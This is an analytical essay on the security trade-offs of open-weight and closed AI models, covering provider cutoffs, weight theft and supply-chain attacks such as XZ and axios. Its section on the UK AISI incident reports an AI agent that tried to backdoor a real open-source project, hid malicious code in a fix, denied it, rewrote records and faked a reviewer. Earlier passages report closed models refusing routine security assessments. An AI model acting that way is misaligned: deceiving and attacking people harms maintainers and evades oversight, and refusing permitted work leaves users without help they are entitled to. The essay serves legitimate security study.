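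Users who download a model also decide what it may do. Provos reports that one closed model flagged him for reading Old Germanic runes, and that another refused to continue a routine security assessment after two of its seven steps. An open-weight model may also refuse requests if its developer trained it to, but the provider has no separate classifier monitoring the conversation. Users can retrain the model if its refusals get in their way, and so can attackers.

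Provos overstates his case when he calls open-weight models "auditable". He complains that closed models hide their values in weights that customers cannot read, but nobody can find a model's values by reading 744 billion numbers either. Users can test a fixed copy as much as they like and be sure that it won't change afterwards, but they still cannot rule out a backdoor.

He also claims that running the weights on one's own hardware "takes every government out of your execution loop". A government can't switch off a model run this way, but it can still forbid companies under its jurisdiction to use it. Brookings reports calls in US policy circles to restrict Chinese open-weight models. A hobbyist might ignore such a ban, but an American bank or hospital would have to stop using GLM-5.2 even though its copy still worked.

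### What it does not secure

GLM-5.2 has roughly 744 billion parameters, according to Resilient Cyber. It uses only about 40 billion of them for each fragment of text it produces, which saves a lot of computation, but the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 744 gigabytes, which requires several of the largest AI chips. Compressing the parameters further reduces this but usually lowers quality somewhat. Hugging Face already had suitable machines and people who knew how to use them. A small firm that downloaded GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack would first have to find somewhere to run it, and if it rented a server, it would again be sending its attack logs to another company.

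The fixed version contains no information about software or attack methods that appeared after its training, and Z.ai has no obligation to publish a successor.

The newest capabilities are the hardest to replace. GLM-5.2 ranked first among open-weight models and fourth overall on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Forlini cites a report that it was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8 in June, so switching from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would have given them roughly what Anthropic was still offering. They also could not have switched on the first evening, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promised the weights for the following week.

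Mythos 5's users were worse off because, according to Anthropic, no other model finds and exploits software flaws as effectively, so they had no equivalent to download. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the model set back the cyber capabilities of America's allies. Provos advises companies to save every exchange with a closed model and use the record to train an open one, which he thinks would recover most of the lost capability. He gives no measurements, and three days of exchanges with Mythos 5 would not have provided much to train on.

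The June order is therefore fairly weak evidence for keeping an open-weight model. It would have been much stronger evidence if it had covered everything Anthropic sold. In the July investigation, GLM-5.2 did work that closed models had refused, which is better evidence.

### Keeping a second closed provider ready

A company can protect itself more cheaply by opening an account with a second closed provider. It doesn't need any hardware and pays mainly for what it uses, although it should test its software on the second model in advance. This would have been enough for most of Fable's users on 12 June, because Lutnick's order named two models from one company and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online.

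Two weeks later, the government was holding back the newest models of both companies. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, their first such request before a launch. OpenAI announced the restricted launch the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

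| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Vetted partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Nobody | Over 100 US organisations | Selected partners |
| 1 July | General public | Vetted partners | Selected partners |
| 9 July | General public | Vetted partners | General public |

For the last days of June, a customer with accounts at both companies could not get the newest model from either. No single order covered both companies. OpenAI had agreed to a request, and a White House official told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) that companies needed no permission to release a model. The practical harm was limited because both providers' previous models remained available and nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

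A formal rule could do more damage if it covered a whole category of models instead of two named ones. The Biden administration planned to add a category for model weights to the export-control list, but the Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had sent or intended to send similar letters to other developers, and whether open-weight models already had the capabilities that worried him.

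Even a small shared risk removes much of the benefit of a second provider. If two providers each have a 1% chance of failing, independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each provider's risk instead comes from causes that would stop both, such as a new export rule, that chance rises to about 0.001 + 0.009², or roughly 1 in 925. The second provider then cuts the risk about ninefold rather than a hundredfold, which is still well worth the price of an account.

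Refusals are more likely to coincide, because the large providers worry about the same kinds of misuse. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026) describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, to look for security flaws in his team's program, OpenWorker. One stopped partway through and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. A second closed provider didn't solve his problem, and his team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng is not a neutral source, since he campaigns for open models and OpenWorker is meant to work with any of them, but his experience fits Hugging Face's.

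Defenders can also ask the providers to relax their safeguards. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* recommends applying to both Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduce refusals for approved defensive work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, but only after the break-in. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued that no frontier provider offers incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She seems to have overlooked these two programmes, which come close.

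Such approval costs much less than a server full of AI chips, and it gives defenders a stronger model than they could download. But they have to obtain it before they need it, they still send their evidence to an outside company, and they can lose it overnight, as Mythos 5's vetted partners did in June. Kelley advised keeping a tested model on one's own machines as a backup while still using the providers' services, which makes sense for any organisation that can afford both.

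Foreign customers face a further risk because American providers are all subject to the same government. A rule based on nationality could cut foreign customers off from two American providers at once while leaving Americans connected. US senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, August 2026) that customers might avoid building American models into critical work if the government could suspend them without notice. A customer in Canada or Germany could choose a backup from a third country, or use Z.ai's own online service. Provos dismisses using Z.ai's service as swapping one foreign vendor for another. This is a good objection to relying on Z.ai alone, but a backup is useful as long as it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the main service.

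## Does release leave less to gain by tricking a developer's staff?

When only one organisation holds a valuable technology, thieves know where to find it. Publishing a model's weights might therefore protect the developer as well as its customers, because thieves would have no reason to trick an employee into handing over a file that anyone can download.

### What an attacker has to gain

Social engineering takes time and can end in prison, so attackers usually save it for people who can give them something they can't easily get elsewhere. A closed developer is the only source of its weights, so anyone who wants them must break into its machines or get an employee to help, knowingly or not. Once the developer publishes the weights, attackers can download them instead. If most attackers only wanted the weights, they would then have little reason to deceive the staff.

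Staff can also be tricked into giving away things other than the weights, which weakens this argument. Suppose an attempt costs *C*, counting the risk of arrest, succeeds with probability *q*, and brings in assets worth *V*. It pays only if *qV* is greater than *C*, so an attempt that costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of success needs a prize worth more than $20 million. If a small developer's weights are worth $30 million to a thief and its other assets are worth $5 million, release cuts the prize from $35 million to $5 million, and the attack no longer pays. If a large developer's weights are worth $300 million and its other assets $200 million, release removes more than half of the prize, but the expected value of what the attacker steals is still $10 million, ten times the cost.

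| Asset | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Worth stealing | Free to download |
| Unreleased successor | Worth stealing | Still worth stealing |
| Research know-how | Worth stealing | Still worth stealing, except for what the developer publishes |
| Customer data | Worth stealing | Still worth stealing, though there may be less of it |
| Signing keys | Let a thief pass off a fake as genuine | The same |
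| Power to alter the next version | Affects users of the service | Affects everyone who installs the new version |

The developer may hold less customer data after release because people who run the model themselves don't send their conversations to the developer. Release could raise or lower the reward for tampering, because an altered hosted model reaches every customer at once but is easier to fix than an altered download.

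Regular release also makes a developer's next model somewhat less valuable to steal. If the developer always publishes a model three months after finishing it, a thief gains at most a three-month head start. One company's releases can also make it less worthwhile to trick another company's staff. If Alexander is right that the best open model is about six months behind the best closed ones, someone who steals a closed model gains roughly those six months.

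### How hard the weights are to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, examines how developers could prevent such thefts. It identifies 38 routes an attacker could take. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sorts these into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials. Other routes involve bribing or blackmailing employees, or getting a spy hired. Stopping one kind of attack often does little against the others, so a developer whose staff could not be tricked or corrupted could still lose its weights through a software flaw.

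The report also describes five classes of attacker and a security level meant to stop each:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
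| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A frontier model costs so much to develop that a $10 million operation to steal one could easily be worthwhile. According to SecurityWeek, the report warns that developers probably could not secure future models that have to interact with the internet, at least with the methods of the time. The report recommends strictly limiting access to the weights, which reduces the attacker's chance of success instead of the reward and lets the developer keep control of the model. If each of 1,000 employees who could copy the weights had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tricked into it in a given year, the chance of at least one success would be 9.5%. With only 20 such employees, it would be 0.2%.

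Some developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The files are so large that such a limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At ten megabytes per second, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than three days to copy out. Anthropic did not claim that its new measures would stop a state that specifically targeted it.

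RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) lists 44 routes by which outsiders could obtain a developer's know-how, the methods that make its models better than its rivals'. A company can lock up weights because they are a set of files, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND thinks that protecting know-how is harder than protecting weights but not hopeless, and that most frontier developers may already be taking many of the basic precautions.

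Published weights contain little of this know-how in a form that people can read. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm (Fortune, 2024). The allegedly stolen files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They would have been just as valuable if Google had published the weights of every model it had.

### What attackers and insiders have reached

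The same article reports that in 2024 a group apparently based in China posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed OpenAI employees malicious attachments, which OpenAI said it had blocked. The Chinese government has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks. A company that publishes its weights still has to read emails from strangers who need help, so the same trick could work there.

In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to a restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They began using it on the day the company announced it, according to Fortune (2026). The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord that collects information about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They partly guessed where the model was hosted. Tom's Hardware reports that they relied on Anthropic's naming habits, which they had learned from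 an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the intrusion had gone any further. The outsiders could use the model, one of the world's most powerful for hacking, but nobody has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic could still cut them off, so they reportedly avoided anything related to hacking and used the model to build simple websites to escape the company's notice.

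Publishing Mythos Preview would have removed any reason to gain access by deception, but it would also have given the model to everyone who wanted it, including people who intended harm. If each of the roughly fifty organisations in Project Glasswing had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so was about 39%, even before counting Anthropic's own contractors. That risk is a good reason to choose fewer partners or check suppliers more carefully. It is a weaker reason to publish the model, because publication would bring about the worst outcome of a leak, which is that everyone gets a copy.

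In October, AI agents run by the security company Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours, as part of a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

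Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's report. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which makes the twelve-hour break-in less impressive. The company had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day.

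Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools and had raised $160 million from investors (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*), while Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral answered that it had looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

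Releasing Claude's weights would not have protected anything Cathedral reached. Developers of open models also have payrolls, suppliers and internal messages, and salary records would help an attacker tempt an employee with a fake job offer. Cathedral's speed also matters for the earlier calculation. If AI agents reduced the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000, with the same chance of success, a $2 million prize would justify it. The small developer's remaining $5 million of assets would then be worth attacking even after it released its weights.

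In the OpenAI case of October 2026, an employee was accused of acting against his own company. On 30 September, staff found a recording device plugged into a television in an executive conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI used its own models to help trace the device to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and fired him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he had no authority to enter the room, that he had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and calendars, and that a camera installed after the discovery filmed him checking behind the television.

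*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing the complaint, reports that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI believed the recorder had been there for about two days and found that its contents were encrypted. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This is only partly reassuring, because the statement didn't cover the conversations the recorder could have picked up.

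Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The complaint does not accuse him of spying for anyone. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

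If the allegations are true, whoever planted the device still thought executives' private conversations were worth hearing more than a year after OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

As far as the companies know or have disclosed, none of the intruders in these 2026 incidents obtained a model's weights. The incidents suggest that attackers want much besides weights. Only the Discord group wanted something that publishing the weights would have given them.

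### Would capable states steal the weights anyway?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different argument about theft in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter of July 2024. Meta had just released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable models. Zuckerberg argued that American companies could not keep such models from China by closing them, as some people proposed, because America's adversaries are very good at espionage, most technology companies are poorly defended, and a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. He expected that if every leading model were closed, a few big companies and hostile states would have them while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

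He was right that a model can fit on a thumb drive. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and shops sell thumb drives that hold a terabyte. The RAND report also partly supports him, since it treats the most capable states as much harder to stop than anyone else. If a state stole a closed model without anyone noticing, a foreign intelligence service could have the weights while universities in the developer's own country did not. Release would at least give those universities the weights too.

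Theft still differs from release in ways that weaken his conclusion. A state that steals a model has to use money and agents it could have used elsewhere. It may fail or get caught, and a developer that discovers the theft can warn others and fix the security flaw. A spy agency that succeeds also has good reason to keep the copy to itself, because sharing it would reveal the theft. When a developer publishes the weights, every state, company and criminal gang can download them the same day at almost no cost.

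Suppose a hostile state has probability *s* of stealing a closed model. Release raises its chance of having the model from *s* to 1. If *s* is already close to 1, as Zuckerberg believes, there is little reason to keep the model closed on that state's account, because it would probably get the model anyway. But release also gives the model to everyone else, including people who want to misuse it and could never have stolen it. The argument about theft doesn't cover them, so it can't settle whether this wider access does more good than harm.

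Zuckerberg did address those people elsewhere in the letter, arguing that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions with more computing power can keep smaller bad actors in check. This may work for spam or ordinary hacking, where defenders can use the same model on a larger scale. It is less convincing for weapons that are cheap to make and expensive to defend against, the case that worried Bostrom. Zuckerberg also overstated what outsiders lose when models are closed, because start-ups and universities can usually pay to use a closed model without having its weights.

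A leaked model can spread as widely as a released one. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta learned from this that restricting access to a model can fail. But Meta had already sent copies to outsiders, so the leak does not show how easily someone could take weights that never leave a developer's own machines.

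Meta has since become much more cautious about releasing its models. It released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open-source later versions.

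This was not a complete reversal, because Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta might stop releasing models if their capabilities changed enough to make it irresponsible. Meta may also have had commercial reasons for keeping its models closed, so the change doesn't prove that his argument about theft was wrong. But a foreign intelligence service that could steal Llama could presumably try to steal Muse Spark too, and Meta evidently no longer thinks the risk of theft is enough reason to publish. Its employees now have to guard a model that attackers can't simply download.

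### Which developers gain

Release protects staff best when the developer has no newer, unreleased model. A university group that publishes its data, code and weights as it goes has few technical secrets left to steal. So does a company that has published its last model and stopped training new ones. If such a developer also leaves hosting to others, it has no customer conversations for attackers to steal. But attackers who don't know this, and suspect that the developer is hiding a better model, may target its staff anyway.

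Release removes only some of what an attacker could gain by tricking staff at companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They publish the weights of some of their most capable models, so there is no reason to steal those, but each new model is worth stealing until its release. Publishing quickly helps by shortening a thief's head start. The companies also have know-how that rivals would like, and a breach could expose the data of any customers of their online services.

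A frontier developer that publishes an older or smaller model but keeps its best one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, gains very little protection against attempts to trick its staff. Most attackers capable of deceiving employees will want the stronger models, the research plans or the customer data, and the release affects none of these. The developer can protect its employees more by letting fewer of them copy the weights and by checking its suppliers' software.

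A developer's publishing account is still worth taking over even when the developer has nothing left to steal. In open-source software, the person who controls that account is often a volunteer maintainer with no security team.

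## Why do attackers target the maintainers of open projects?

Almost all users of an open-source project install the official version rather than a stranger's copy, so a maintainer's next release may run on millions of machines even though the code is public. An attacker who wants to control those machines can try to become a maintainer or take over a maintainer's account. Attackers have done both in recent years.

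### How a stranger took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the software alone in his spare time. Administrators use another program, OpenSSH, to log in to servers remotely. Several versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, had modified OpenSSH to load a component that used XZ, so XZ ended up inside OpenSSH too. Whoever controlled XZ could therefore hope to get into a very large number of servers.

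Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, followed by others. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's changes was taking too long, although the maintainer, Lasse Collin, had already accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether a sister project was still maintained. Collin apologised, and later explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else. The next day Kumar asked why Tan couldn't approve changes directly.

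The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably sock puppets, false identities meant to push Collin into giving Tan more control. By the end of 2022 Tan could approve changes alone, and in March 2023 published a version of XZ for the first time. Two days later, Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software.

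Tan began the attack on 23 February 2024 by hiding a backdoor in files that looked like test data, and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The script that activated the backdoor was only in the archive that Linux distributors download, so no one reading the project's public source code would have seen it. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

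Tan then had to get the new version into Linux. When a testing tool reported errors in it, Tan published version 5.6.1, which contained a misleading explanation, a real fix and an updated backdoor. An account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt this version, and other accounts with no history elsewhere supported the request. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security company Kaspersky, reproduces their messages. When a Debian developer questioned the request, one of the accounts complained that a policy debate was holding up an important fix. Debian adopted the version on 27 March.

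Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its speed on a test version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and warned the public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. By then the backdoor had reached the test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

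### What openness did for each side

*Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (Corbet, 2024) argues that open-source projects benefit from accepting help from people their maintainers have never met, and from giving those people responsibility. Tan exploited this. Nobody had to interview Tan, check a passport or pay a salary, whereas many companies would have wanted at least a name they could verify. Two years of useful work looked like good evidence that Tan was acting in good faith.

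Openness also helped Freund. He had no connection with XZ, but he could trace a half-second delay into its code without asking permission. If he had reported the delay to XZ's maintainers instead of investigating it, the report would have reached Tan. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could have complained to the vendor, but would have found the cause much harder to investigate.

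Freund's discovery is weaker evidence for public source code than it may seem. The malicious files were public for five weeks, and nobody found the backdoor by reading them. According to Securelist, most of it was in a form that people cannot read. Freund noticed a symptom, which he might easily have missed if the backdoor had been a little faster. Corbet seems right to conclude that the discovery took a great deal of luck and a community in which skilled people can look into odd behaviour.

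Some of the luck may have come from a change to Linux that would have stopped OpenSSH from loading XZ. A programmer proposed it on 29 February, and the project concerned accepted it on 5 March. Cox repeats speculation that the attacker knew the change was coming and had to hurry. That might explain why the backdoor was slow and produced errors.

Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Corbet thinks it reasonable to suspect a state because the attack took patience and skill. Securelist considers a small team or one person with several identities. It also raises the stranger possibility that Tan was a genuine contributor whom others manipulated or recruited in early 2024. The malicious changes were made at unusual hours for Tan's account, which fits that theory but could also mean that a second person was using the account or that Tan was rushing. If Tan began honestly, the attackers needed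 weeks instead of years, and even a thorough check on Tan in 2022 would have found nothing wrong.

The XZ attack had at least one precedent, although Cox describes it as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. In 2018, the tired maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package with around two million downloads a week, gave it to a stranger who had offered to help. The new maintainer added code that stole bitcoin from users of one wallet app.

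### How a fake video call reached OpenAI

Attackers can skip the years of useful work by stealing the account of someone who has already done it. Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to exchange data with web servers. Programmers download it from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News reports nearly 100 million downloads a week, while Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports over 300 million.

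Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of the attack, which Openwall (2026) reproduces in part. About two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a well-known company contacted him. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness, and they invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels full of its LinkedIn posts. They then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting. When he joined, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave the attackers remote control of the machine.

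The attackers took Saayman's npm credentials and published two malicious versions of axios, which installed the same kind of remote-control program on other people's computers. Saayman's two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, didn't stop them. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* describes how another contributor, DigitalBrainJS, tried to limit the damage by working around an access problem, warning users that reports of the attack were disappearing from the project's page, and contacting npm directly. npm removed the versions and revoked the stolen credentials within about three hours. Saayman replied about an hour later.

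People download axios about 100 million times a week, or about 1.8 million times in three hours. Far fewer downloads would have included the malicious code, because many programs are set to use a particular older version, but even 1% would have been 18,000.

The Hacker News attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that had targeted founders of cryptocurrency companies and their investors. Other maintainers then reported similar approaches. The targets included the creator of Lodash, another very popular JavaScript package, and engineers at Socket, a company that sells protection against such attacks. All of these attempts failed. Pelle Wessman, who helps maintain the testing tool Mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast but refused to install an app that supposedly fixed an error. The attackers then asked him to type a command, and when he refused that too, they deleted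 the conversation.

One of the machines that ran the malicious code belonged to OpenAI. According to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process that signs its Mac programs downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1 on 31 March. That process had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT's desktop app and several other programs.

OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the process loaded it. OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside firm to investigate, replaced the certificate, published new versions of its Mac programs, and worked with Apple so that no new software signed with the old certificate could pass Apple's checks. It gave users until 8 May to update before it fully revoked the old certificate, because Macs would then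 block new downloads of the older programs. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, stolen its intellectual property or altered its software.

The attackers got this close to OpenAI's signing key without having to deceive anyone at the company. OpenAI keeps its strongest weights private, but it builds its products with software that outsiders maintain. A developer can therefore reject openness for its own technology and still depend on whether a maintainer like Saayman recognises a fake error message.

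### An AI agent tries to deceive a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, though no one had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Its instructions neither suggested deceiving people nor ruled it out.

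UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took such actions. AISI warns against treating the 19 actions as separate incidents, since most came from one agent pursuing one plan.

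That agent spent 34 hours on the plan, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It had found a public project whose name matched a word from the exercise, and wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulated network would install that project's updates. The agent researched two developers, worked out when its target was likely to be online, and submitted a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes. It also used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It tried three versions of the malicious code, but the maintainer rejected the change.

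AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the agent think it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

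In October AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that the targets it had called "personas" were real. The researchers took the model's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In separate trials, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

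With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even with all 16, it attacked in every trial where the task continued. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 trials. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also mentions a September evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

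### What happens when campaigns get cheaper

| | XZ Utils | axios | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent before the malicious release or request | 28 months | About two weeks | Part of a 34-hour effort |
| Way in | Became a maintainer | Stole a maintainer's credentials | Asked a maintainer to accept code |
| Outcome | Backdoor public for 34 days | Malicious versions live for about three hours | Maintainer refused |

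Deceiving a maintainer used to take a lot of skilled work. If one person spent half their time on the XZ attack for 28 months, at a full-time salary of $150,000 a year, the labour cost about $175,000. If an AI agent could make a cruder attempt for $2,000, with a 1% chance of success, the same money would pay for 87 attempts on different projects, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 58%. Most of those projects would be worth much less to an attacker than XZ, but an attacker who only wants passwords or cryptocurrency may not mind.

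Nobody, including AISI, has measured the $2,000 or the 1%. AISI's test showed that an agent can research a target, invent supporters and keep trying for more than a day without human help, but not that this works. Putting three malicious versions in one public discussion was also clumsy. Repeated attempts would become less likely to succeed, because maintainers warn one another and hosting sites block suspicious accounts. Still, the test suggests that maintainers should expect many more attempts, and even a failed one takes up a volunteer's evening.

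Criminals can't normally use Mythos 5 with its classifiers switched off, but they can download open-weight models. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models will soon be able to do what AISI's agent did, if they can't already. Releasing the weights of capable models would then put more pressure on the maintainers of open software.

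Human attackers are already using AI for parts of this work. In August 2026 Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in supply-chain attacks on open-source software, and warned that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). In November, attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to distribute a backdoor, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026).

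### A volunteer's protections and a company's

Companies fall for impostors too. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers to recognise deception, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean using a stolen identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. But when his new work laptop began loading malware, the company's security staff noticed and isolated the laptop within about half an hour.

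Volunteer maintainers usually have nobody watching for attacks. Attackers got what they needed to publish malicious versions of axios from the computer of its maintainer, Saayman, and other people discovered those versions before he responded. OpenAI, by contrast, could pay outside investigators and get help from Apple within days. A company also has someone on duty at night who can cancel a stolen password, and it can give employees separate machines for publishing software. Many maintainers publish from the same laptop they use for email and video calls.

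Volunteers do have some advantages. They can ignore a stranger's request without losing a customer, and their discussions are often public, so a bystander can warn them, as one did in AISI's case. But being free to refuse can be weak protection. Collin owed Kumar and Ens nothing and still felt that he had let people down.

### What people have tried

Paying maintainers is the most obvious remedy, but it wouldn't stop every attack. In 2014, after researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, the Linux Foundation and several large technology companies began funding neglected projects. The German government set up its Sovereign Tech Fund for similar purposes in 2022. Money might have helped Collin a lot, because complaints about slow progress put less pressure on a maintainer who has time to answer them. But Corbet points out that paid, unstressed maintainers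 also welcome help from outsiders, so a patient attacker could still earn their trust. A salary alone wouldn't have helped Saayman recognize the fake meeting either. Funding would protect maintainers better if some of it paid for a separate publishing machine and a colleague who could step in.

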